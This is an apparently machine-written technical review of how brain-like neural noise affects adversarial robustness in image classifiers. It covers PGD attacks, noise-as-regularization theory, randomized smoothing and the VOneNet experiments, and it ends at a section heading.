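# Neural noise as a source of brain-like robustness in artificial networks

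## Neural noise, adversarial perturbations and the hypothesis that joins them

Neural noise is the variation in a neuron's response to repeated presentations of the same stimulus. Artificial neural networks, the layered systems of simple units behind modern image recognition, normally have none, so after training the same image always produces the same output. They also have a weakness that people largely lack, because someone who knows a network's inner workings can make it classify a school bus as an ostrich by altering the photograph too slightly for people to see. Since 2020 several groups have found that adding brain-like noise to artificial networks makes them harder to fool. It is less clear why. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology*, Joel Dapello, who co-led two of these studies, called the way noise interacts with the other brain-like parts of the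 models "a pretty open question".

### Neural noise

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. When an animal sees the same striped pattern repeatedly, a V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) each time. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, measured this variability in cats and found that the variance of the response across repeats was roughly proportional to its mean. This is close to a Poisson process, the usual model for events that occur independently at some average rate, in which the variance of the count equals its mean. A neuron that averages 4 spikes per presentation would then have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so it could easily fire 2 spikes on one trial and 6 on the next. If a stronger stimulus raised the average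 to 16, the standard deviation would rise to 4.

Neurons differ a good deal in how much their responses to the same stimulus vary. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex*, a 2025 analysis of 154 cat neurons, gave each neuron a higher score the further its response to a single showing of a film departed from its average response. One example neuron scored 0.31 and another 0.87.

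The word "noise" suggests something random and useless, but it is not certain that neural noise is either. Carandini found that the voltage inside the cell fluctuates only modestly between repeats, by about 3 or 4 millivolts in one typical neuron. But a neuron fires only when its voltage crosses a threshold, and many stimuli bring the voltage barely up to that threshold, so a small fluctuation can make the difference between hardly any spikes and many. The threshold is a deterministic mechanism that amplifies the noise. Carandini could not say whether the brain gains anything from this, and *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) still describes the question as debated. The paper notes that cortical neurons vary far more than neurons at the sensory periphery, which is part of why people suspect the variation has a use.

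Engineers can add noise to an artificial network in two places. Image noise is random variation added to the input pixels, and internal noise is random variation added to the network's own units. If h stands for the early layers of a network, g for the later ones and η for the noise, image noise gives g(h(x + η)) and internal noise gives g(h(x) + η). The early layers filter image noise, so its size and pattern at the later units depend on the image and on what those layers have learned. With internal noise, the experimenter chooses the size and pattern directly. For example, *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) uses a stochastic front end, a first stage that imitates early sensory neurons and their noise. The variance of each unit's noise equals the unit's activity. The experimenter can also choose the noise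 covariance, which describes how much each unit's noise varies and how the noise of different units varies together, as it does in cortex.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a network err. The size of the change is measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with each pixel treated as a coordinate. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Attack strength, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make under the stated norm. A value of ε in one norm has no direct counterpart in another, so a value such as ε = 0.6 is meaningful only when the norm is given.

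Dapello and colleagues attacked ordinary image classifiers with very low L∞ limits of 1/1020 and 1/255, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A standard digital image has 256 levels of brightness, so a change of 1/255 is one level. These attacks, together with comparable ones in the other two norms, reduced the classifiers' accuracy nearly to chance.

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the network, including its gradients. The most common is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a benchmark for attacks of this type. It works on the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a network with weights θ does badly at giving image x its correct label y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting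 the image:

1. Start from a random image within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which a slight change to that pixel would raise the loss. Move each pixel a small step α in that direction.
3. If any pixel now lies further than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. Return to step 2.

For the L∞ norm, the update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient and Π is the correction in the last step. The procedure increases the loss, and is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

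That conjecture matters for noisy networks because their gradients are random. Each pass through the network gives a somewhat different answer, so the gradient from a single pass may mislead an attacker. The result can be gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the attacker's gradients are uninformative, even though it is no harder to fool. An attacker can respond by averaging over many passes. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of success, is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so it overstates the network's robustness whenever the attack is weak.

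Common corruptions are a separate test, made up of changes such as blur, fog or random pixel noise that are not designed to fool any network. The standard collection, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Success on one test does not carry over to the other. Dapello and colleagues found that a network hardened against L∞ attacks did substantially worse than an ordinary network on corrupted images, while a leading defence against corruptions gave virtually no protection against white-box attacks.

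The hardened network in that comparison came from adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarially perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express this as min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]. The attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image, and training picks the weights θ that do best on average against those perturbations. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. The method takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Quanta Magazine reports that it also protects best against the kind of attack used in training, which is one reason researchers have looked to biology for a more general defense.

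### Features that predict the label but break easily

One influential explanation for why such tiny changes work is that networks rely on real patterns in the data that people do not notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] is positive. It is robust if the correlation stays positive under the worst perturbation δ that ε permits, so that E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] is also positive. A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition. "Furriness" might be robust. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels could predict the label just as well, but a perturbation no larger than the pattern itself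 could reverse it.

Their main experiment tests whether such features exist in ordinary photographs. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. A new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from their visible content would consistently misclassify normal images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify real photographs.

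They also ran the reverse test, building a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with considerable robust accuracy, so robustness can come from changing the available features without changing the training method.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge some of the account's limits themselves. They cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. A defence that only steers a network towards better features might leave such bugs in place. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the sharp line between the features people use and the ones they don't. It argues that many non-robust features are entangled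 with robust ones and make more sense to people than the perturbations suggest.

### The hypothesis

If brittle features cause adversarial vulnerability, noise is a plausible remedy. When a feature shows up only as a slight difference in the activity of a few units, noise in those units will hide it, so a network trained with noise will do better to rely on sturdier features. Ilyas and colleagues' work on adversarial training hints at this. In a simplified problem with two Gaussian clouds of data, they calculated that adversarial training makes a classifier treat the data as more spread out than they are, which in effect adds uncertainty to the non-robust feature.

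The hypothesis that noise gives artificial networks a brain-like robustness contains three claims:

1. The robustness claim: noise makes networks harder to fool.
2. The learning claim: it does so by changing what they learn.
3. The resemblance claim: what they learn is closer to what brains and people use.

Each can fail even if the one before it holds. Noise might protect a network only while it is switched on, by blurring the perturbation or confusing the attacker, and leave the learned features as brittle as before. Researchers can check this by training a network with noise, turning the noise off and attacking again. It is fairly well established that noise can in principle alter what a network learns. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analysed a simple type of network whose units feed back on one another, and showed that internal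 noise can decide between solutions that would otherwise be equally good. However, this result does not concern adversarial attacks, and the solution that noise favours need not be more robust.

A more robust network isn't necessarily brain-like, since it could depend on robust features that no animal uses. To test for resemblance to brains, researchers mostly use neural predictivity, the share of variance in recorded neural responses that a network's units can predict. Dapello and colleagues, for example, fitted a regression from each network's units to the responses of 102 V1 neurons on some of 450 images and scored its predictions on the rest. This measure is coarse, since *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that networks with similar predictivity differ greatly in how easily a tiny perturbation disrupts those predictions. Resemblance to people needs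 separate tests, which look for human-shared features, properties of the input that both a network and people use to recognise things.

*A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) defends a separate proposal, that the brain uses its noise to try out changes while it learns.

### A shared constraint or a shared environment

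If brains and artificial networks do resemble each other, the resemblance still needs explaining, because their origins are so different. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) points out that evolution and development shaped brains under strict energy budgets, while engineers optimise networks on digital hardware with abundant computing power. A sceptic will reply that the resemblance needs no special explanation, because both deal with similar images and similar tasks.

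The sceptic's reply is a short version of the environment explanation, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) develop furthest in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They observed that as vision models and language models grow, the two kinds increasingly represent the same items as similar, and they propose that all such systems are converging on one statistical model of reality. If so, noise in the learner is a side issue. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) instead attributes convergence to the task, arguing that hard tasks have few minimal solutions, so systems that find one will resemble each other.

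According to the constraint explanation, a learner with unreliable parts must favour features that survive the unreliability, whether evolution or an engineer built it. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes more generally that systems represent the world alike to the extent that they share constraints in their senses, goals, energy supply and data. The environment is one of these constraints, so the two explanations are not strict rivals. The paper points out that standard image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, a consistent difference that does not look like incomplete progress towards a common goal. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) likewise argues that task-trained networks often match the properties of real neurons, and that theories which add a few basic biological constraints recover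 more features of the brain's algorithms.

The relabelling experiment showed that the photographs in CIFAR-10 contain predictive patterns that people ignore and networks exploit, so the statistics of those images alone cannot determine which features a learner will adopt. A defender of the environment explanation can answer that a few thousand small photographs per class are a poor sample of the world. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that anyone understands the brain well enough to copy its robustness and expects using vastly more data to be more successful. A cleaner test is to train two networks on the same images and task, one with internal noise and one without. If only the environment matters, they should end up equally brain-like.

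The natural abstraction hypothesis, from research on AI alignment, also gives noise a central role. John Wentworth set it out in 2021 in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*. It holds that the information about a physical system that matters far away from it fits into a short summary, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries. For example, predicting how a circuit behaves requires knowing a resistor's resistance but not the motions of its molecules. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions. A summary is natural if the parts of a system are independent of one another once the summary is known, and if each part alone is enough to work out the summary. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. If one agent's concept meets them, and a second agent makes the same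 predictions with concepts that also account for all the dependence between the parts, the first agent's concept must be a function of the second agent's concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* objects that the concepts a system forms are determined by what it can sense, so a machine with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue".

In Wentworth's argument, noise between distant parts of a physical system wipes out detail before any observer could use it. This noise affects every learner alike, so it belongs with the environment explanation. Neural noise and internal noise act inside the learner, on detail that has already arrived. Non-robust features are preserved in the camera's pixels, where a standard network can find them, so if noise is what keeps people from relying on them, that noise must act inside the observer.

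## Theory: what training with noise does to a learner

A network trained with noise has to do well on average over many slightly different versions of each input, rather than on the exact training data. For small noise, a simple formula gives the difference between these two goals. The formula explains why noise can make a network rely less on brittle features, and helps explain why this sometimes fails.

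### Noise as a penalty

Write L(x) for the loss on one input x with the weights held fixed. Add noise ξ whose components are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because each component of ξ averages to zero. In the last term, the products of different components also average to zero, and the square of each component averages to σ². What remains is

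E[L(x + ξ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the second derivatives along each input. Training with noise is therefore much like training without noise on a loss that includes an extra penalty. The penalty is large wherever the loss curves steeply upward around a training example.

For a linear model with output w · x, target t and loss (w · x − t)², the second derivative along input i is 2wᵢ². The trace is 2‖w‖², so the penalty is σ²‖w‖². The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic in x, so its third and higher derivatives are zero. Training with noise therefore penalizes large weights, which favors solutions that avoid features useful only with a large weight.

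For a network with output y(x), the same calculation gives a penalty with two parts: σ²‖∇y‖², which depends on how steeply the output changes with the input, and σ²(y − t)∇²y, which depends on how the output curves. The second part is a problem because it can be negative without limit. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it drops out at the minimum of the loss, because the network's output for each input is then close to the average target for that input, and y − t averages to almost zero. That leaves σ²‖∇y‖² as the whole penalty. (Bishop's loss has a factor of ½, so his penalty is half as large.) The argument assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the average target.

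An attacker exploits the same gradient, ∇y. A small perturbation δ changes the output by about ∇y · δ, and the largest change possible within an L2 limit of ε is ε‖∇y‖. Training with noise reduces ‖∇y‖, which makes the network less vulnerable to small attacks. Random noise on d inputs has a total length of about σ√d, but it typically moves the output by only σ‖∇y‖, because most of it is perpendicular to the gradient. A perturbation of the same length along the gradient moves the output √d times as far. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so that factor is about 55. This is why noise usually has to be much larger than the perturbations it protects against.

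In *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) had already described the effect as smoothing. A network trained on noisy inputs effectively learns a blurred version of its target, in which a sharp step becomes a ramp. They also pointed out that the network needs many more training presentations to average over the noise.

Bishop repeated the derivation for cross-entropy, a common loss for classification. For a logistic unit that turns a total input a into a probability y, the penalty is ½σ²y(1 − y)‖∇a‖². The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so noise matters most for inputs near the boundary between classes.

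The derivation also applies to internal noise if the activity of the noisy units replaces the input. The penalty then limits how strongly the output depends on those units. In *May the Noise be with you*, Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) tried to write the noisy loss of a whole network as one formula, so that training would not need random samples. They model Gaussian noise in the first layer during training, remove it afterwards, and report robustness similar to that from adversarial training. However, the variance of the outputs in their approximation depends only on σ, not on the later weights. In a real network, the later weights magnify or shrink the noise, and this effect produces the penalty on the gradient. Some of the robustness they report may therefore come from their loss, which rewards a wide gap between the correct output and the others, rather than from the noise itself.

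### A choice between two features

A small example shows how the penalty can change which features a learner relies on. Labels are +1 or −1. Feature A equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. Feature B is always 0.1 times the label. B is like the useful but non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, because it predicts the label perfectly but is very small.

Without noise, the best linear rule multiplies B by 10 and ignores A. It never makes a mistake, but changing B by slightly more than 0.1 can reverse its answer.

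When independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each feature, the sign of B matches the label with probability Φ(0.1/0.5) = Φ(0.2), or about 58%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The sign of A matches it with probability 0.95 · Φ(2) + 0.05 · Φ(−2), or about 93%. The penalty also discourages relying on B. A weight of 10 on B incurs a penalty of σ²‖w‖² = 0.25 × 100 = 25, while a rule that ignores both features has a squared error of only 1. The best linear rule under this noise has weights of 0.71 on A and 0.14 on B. Because B is so faint, it contributes only about 2% of the output when the two features agree.

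Switching the noise off after training does not change these weights. The rule then classifies 95% of inputs correctly, and an attacker has to change both features by about 0.85 to reverse a correct answer. In this example, noise makes the learner harder to fool by changing what it learns, but lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs by five percentage points.

The result changes if the learner has 100 copies of B, each with independent noise. Averaging the copies keeps the signal at 0.1 and reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 0.05. The sign of the average is correct with probability Φ(2), or about 98%, which is better than A. But a change of slightly more than 0.1 to every copy still reverses the answer.

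| Rule | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Change to each input that reverses a correct answer (L∞) | Total length of that change (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 100% | 58% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A alone | 95% | 93% | 1 | 1 |
| Average of 100 copies of B | 100% | 98% | 0.1 | 1 |

A learner with A and all 100 copies would rely on the copies about twice as much as on A. Changing every input by 0.15 would then be enough to fool it every time.

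Images contain many values for this kind of averaging. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528. Suppose a pattern carries the label by shifting each value by one brightness level, 1/255. Under image noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the range from black to white, a learner that averaged over the whole image could still read the label correctly about 99.9% of the time. An attacker could reverse the pattern by changing each value by slightly more than one level.

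Noise therefore removes brittle features only when the learner cannot average it away. Averaging fails when only a few units carry the feature, or when the noise is correlated across units, as it partly is in cortex.

### Escaping noise by amplifying the signal

A network with internal noise can also protect a feature by amplifying a single copy, instead of averaging over many. In the notation g(h(x) + η), the network can multiply the activity h(x) by a factor k and divide the weights that receive it by k. This leaves the noise-free output unchanged but reduces the effect of the noise η to 1/k of what it was. If the network amplifies feature B by 100, the signal is 10 against a noise standard deviation of 0.5, so the noise has little effect. The penalty falls by a factor of k², and the formula puts no limit on k.

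Ordinary networks can do this easily. Rectified linear units pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. As Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) note in *Not all solutions are created equal*, a network of these units computes the same function if any unit's incoming weights grow by some factor and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. A network can't escape image noise this way, because the noise enters before any of the weights and the network amplifies it along with the signal.

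The simplest of three ways to block the escape from internal noise is to fix the weights that come before the noise. The image networks of Dapello, Marques and colleagues add noise after fixed filters that match recordings from primate neurons. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, did the same for speech recognition, adding noise after a fixed model of the inner ear. Arous and colleagues add noise after a trained layer, so their network lacks this protection. They also suggest letting training choose σ, which would make the noise even easier to escape, because lowering σ reduces the loss whenever the average output already favours the correct label.

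Another obstacle is a limit on how strongly a unit can respond. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so beyond some point amplification only makes them respond the same way to different inputs. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) uses an extreme version, in which each unit compares its input d with two independent draws of noise and fires only if d exceeds exactly one of them. Its average response is 2F(d)(1 − F(d)), where F(d) is the probability that a draw of noise falls below d. With Gaussian noise, the average response is 0.5 when the input is zero, 0.27 at one standard deviation above zero, and 0.003 at three, so amplifying the input to such a unit would silence it. Ikemoto designed the units to study how networks might learn with simpler hardware, not as a defence against attacks.

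Noise can also grow with the signal. If its standard deviation is proportional to the signal, amplification does not improve the signal-to-noise ratio. The noise that Carandini measured in cortex grows more slowly. Its variance is roughly proportional to the average response, so its standard deviation grows roughly as the square root of that response, and doubling the signal-to-noise ratio takes about four times as much activity. Amplification can therefore still reduce the effect of brain-like noise, unless something else limits the neuron's activity.

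### Randomized smoothing

Bishop's formula applies to small noise and describes an average, so it cannot guarantee anything about the worst perturbation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, for Gaussian image noise of any size. Take any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g classifies an image x by a vote, choosing the class that f most often picks when it sees x + ε, with fresh noise ε of standard deviation σ each time. Let pA be the probability of the winning class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose L2 length is below

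R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For example, if σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.64. If f were right 99% of the time under the same noise, R would rise to about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy images by δ. We know only that f gives the winning class for a share pA of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all classifiers with that property, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because the shift carries the cloud straight across it. In this worst case, the winning class keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the votes. That share is more than half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula for R when pB = 1 − pA. Guaranteeing a larger radius would require knowing more about f, because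 the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

This guarantee is consistent with the example of the 100 copies. Smoothing does not change a linear rule, and R equals the true distance to the boundary. Under noise with σ = 0.5, the average of the 100 copies is right with probability Φ(2), which gives R = 0.5 × 2 = 1. This matches the L2 length in the table and the value for feature A when A is correct. Gaussian noise ensures that reversing the answer takes a certain total length of change, but an attacker can still spread that length thinly over many inputs. For a photograph with 150,528 values, R = 0.64 covers a change of about 0.0017 to every value at once, which is less than half a brightness level. It would cover the weaker of the two L∞ attacks that Dapello, Marques and colleagues used (1/1020), but not the stronger one (1/255).

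The theorem also applies to noise added to the internal activity h(x), in which case the radius R limits how far the activity may move. If the early layers turn an image change of length r into an activity change of at most Kr, the guaranteed radius for the image is R/K. Amplifying the activity by k raises K by the same factor, so the image radius shrinks unless the votes become correspondingly more certain. The brain-like noise of the stochastic front ends fits the theorem less easily because its variance changes with the signal. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) extended the guarantee to noise levels that differ between inputs, but only where the level is constant throughout the region the guarantee covers.

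#### What smoothing costs

No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by running the network on noisy copies of each image. They used 100 copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for pA, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. This took 110 seconds per photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. *RRISE* (2026) puts the graphics-processor time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at more than 1,500 hours. Large radii require especially many copies. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000, even if every noisy copy receives the same label. A prediction without a certificate takes only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

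The stochastic front ends, by contrast, produce their output after a single noisy pass, as Dapello and colleagues point out. They have no certificate of robustness, so their robustness can only be tested with attacks.

Adding noise when a network makes a decision helps little unless the network was also trained with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10 with and without noise in training, for perturbations with an L1 length of up to 0.5. Three methods certified between 10% and 13% of images without training noise, hardly better than guessing, and between 56% and 70% with it. The paper's own method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and is nearly ten times faster.

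#### How much smoothing can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as a stated value. The table gives ImageNet results.

| Method | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 | L2 radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Denoising before classification, 2022 method, rerun by Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
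| Single model for denoising and classification, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Noise level chosen for each image, Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| No noise, 2026 | not given | 22.4% | not given |

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed the 2022 method, which cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise from images) before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The single model in the third row comes from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), which trains one network to give matching responses to clean and noisy versions of an image. Its figures come from 500 images, so the gap of 0.4 percentage points at radius 0.5 would amount to two images. Its advantage at radius 2.0 is larger.

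Most of these methods pick the best σ separately for each radius, so their results overstate how well any single σ works. Sun and colleagues found that no single σ does well at every radius. With σ = 0.5, the 2022 method classified 74.4% of unaltered images correctly but certified none at radius 2.0. Raising σ to 1.0 let it certify 24.0% at that radius but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 56.0%. Sun and colleagues' system picks a noise level for each image, so it can cover all radii.

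The main alternative to smoothing uses no noise. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. Their guarantee is certain, whereas smoothing's is only very probable, and it needs just one pass through the network. At radius 1.0, their network of 2 billion parameters certified less than half as many ImageNet images as the best smoothing methods. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues certified 55.8% of images at radius 0.42, while *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists 63.4% at radius 0.5 for SmoothAdv, a smoothing method from 2019. Small differences between such figures are weak evidence, since *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* lists only 54% for SmoothAdv at radius 0.5.

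Smoothing is the strongest theoretical support for the claim that noise makes networks harder to fool, because no future attack can overturn the guarantee. It offers less support for the claim that noise works by changing what a network learns, because in the 2022 method the classifier can be an ordinary one trained without noise, and the robustness comes from the denoiser and the vote.

### Noise in the input and noise in the weights

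Even when noise changes what a network computes, it may not change the network's internal representations. Braun and colleagues analysed this in a network with two linear layers, ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁x is the hidden representation of the input x. They compared representations using the similarity matrix, which lists how similar the hidden responses to each pair of inputs are. Two networks align in this sense if their similarity matrices match.

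Many pairs of weights compute the same function. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but can alter the similarity matrix almost arbitrarily. Braun and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that solves its task perfectly even though its hidden responses, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant.

Input noise does not limit this freedom. Noise of variance σ² raises the expected loss by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖², which is the linear penalty again with a factor of ½. This penalty depends only on the product W₂W₁, where Q cancels out, so two networks can be equally robust to input noise and have completely different representations. Doing well on new data does not limit the freedom either. In this setting, two learners can therefore share an environment and a task and still differ in their internal representations.

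When the noise is in the parameters instead, fluctuations in W₂ cause an error that grows with the hidden activity W₂ multiplies. Fluctuations in W₁ cause an error that grows with the size of W₂, which passes it on. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises in proportion to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains all the training inputs. Q does not cancel in this expression. If each layer is a single weight, the product has to be 4 and the input is 1, then weights of 2 and 2 give a penalty of 8, while weights of 8 and ½ give 64.25, so amplifying the signal no longer helps. In the full network, minimizing this penalty leaves only the freedom to rotate or reflect the hidden representation, which does not change the similarity matrix. The training data then determine that matrix completely, so any two networks that solve the same task and are as robust as possible to parameter noise must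 align.

Neither theorem covers neural noise, which is variation in activity, but the same algebra applies. Noise in the hidden units adds a penalty proportional to ‖W₂‖² alone. The network can shrink this penalty towards zero by amplifying its hidden activity, so the noise alone does not determine the representation. If something such as a limited energy supply also caps the total hidden activity, the best solution has the same similarity matrix as under parameter noise, apart from its overall scale. Internal noise can therefore make representations align in a linear network, but only if amplification is limited. In nonlinear networks, noise may also favour sparse codes, in which few units respond at once.

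Alignment in this sense is separate from robustness to attacks. Parameter noise does not limit how the network responds to input directions that never occur in the training data, so an attacker could use those directions. Input noise suppresses such responses but does not constrain the representation. Braun and colleagues confirmed this in networks of 1,024 rectified linear units trained to recognise handwritten digits. They altered the trained networks without changing their outputs on the training data. Adding responses to unused input directions made the networks more sensitive to input noise but not to parameter noise. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding useless ones made the networks more sensitive to parameter noise instead, although duplicates did less harm because their noise partly averaged out.

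The proofs cover only networks of two linear layers that have already reached the lowest possible error. They show which solutions are best under noise, regardless of how the network learned, but not whether training will find them. When both kinds of noise are present, the result also requires inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. An aligned representation reflects the training task, so it would resemble a brain's only if the brain had adapted to a similar task under similar limits. Alignment can also arise without noise. The digit networks' representations matched the structure of their task before Braun and colleagues tested them with any noise, because training had started from small weights.

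## Experiments that put noisy model neurons in front of image classifiers

In theory, internal noise helps most when a network cannot reduce its effect by amplifying the signal. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues built such networks, called VOneNets, by replacing the first layers of ordinary image classifiers with a fixed, noisy model of V1 and training the remaining layers on ImageNet as usual. Each part of the model corresponds to something in V1, so they could remove one part at a time and measure what it contributed.

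### A model of V1 as the first stage

The main network, VOneResNet50, is based on ResNet50, a widely used classifier with 50 layers. The V1 model replaces ResNet50's first group of layers, and a trained layer then compresses its output to the input size of the remaining layers. The V1 model has three stages, and its parameters stay fixed during training.

The first stage is a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges, and it responds most strongly where the image contains similar stripes. At a distance u across the stripes and v along them, its weight is proportional to

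exp(−u²/2σᵤ² − v²/2σᵥ²) · cos(2πfu + φ),

where f is the spatial frequency (the number of stripes per degree of the visual field), φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σᵤ and σᵥ set the size and shape of the patch. Physiologists have measured how orientation, spatial frequency, size and shape are distributed among V1 neurons in monkeys. Dapello and colleagues drew 512 filters at random from those distributions and applied each one at 56 × 56 positions in the image. The filters are 25 pixels wide, against 7 in ResNet50's first layer, so they cover a much wider range of stripe widths.

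In the second stage, half of the filters become simple cells and half become complex cells, the two main types of V1 neuron. A simple cell passes on only positive filter responses, so it responds only if the light and dark stripes in the image roughly line up with the filter's. A complex cell outputs √((a² + b²)/2), where a and b are the responses of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. Its response stays about the same when the stripes in the image shift sideways.

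The third stage adds independent Gaussian noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity. The noise is therefore larger relative to the response when activity is low, so the scale of the activity matters. Dapello and colleagues rescaled the activity to match the spike counts of real V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, which average 0.324 with a stimulus and 0.073 without one. At 0.324 spikes, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the typical response. After adding the noise, they scaled the activity back to a range that suits the later layers.

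The choice of 25 milliseconds was somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows over what period the brain adds up V1's spikes. Over 200 milliseconds, the average response is 1.38 spikes and the standard deviation is 1.17, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. But networks with windows between 25 and 200 milliseconds performed similarly, and those with shorter windows were slightly more robust to attacks.

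The model's noise differs from real neural noise in two ways. Real spike counts are whole numbers, but the model uses continuous Gaussian noise because whole-number noise would block the attacker's gradients and so cause gradient masking. The model's noise is also independent between units, whereas real V1 neurons share some of their noise. The noise stays on both during training and when the network classifies new images.

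### Results on ImageNet

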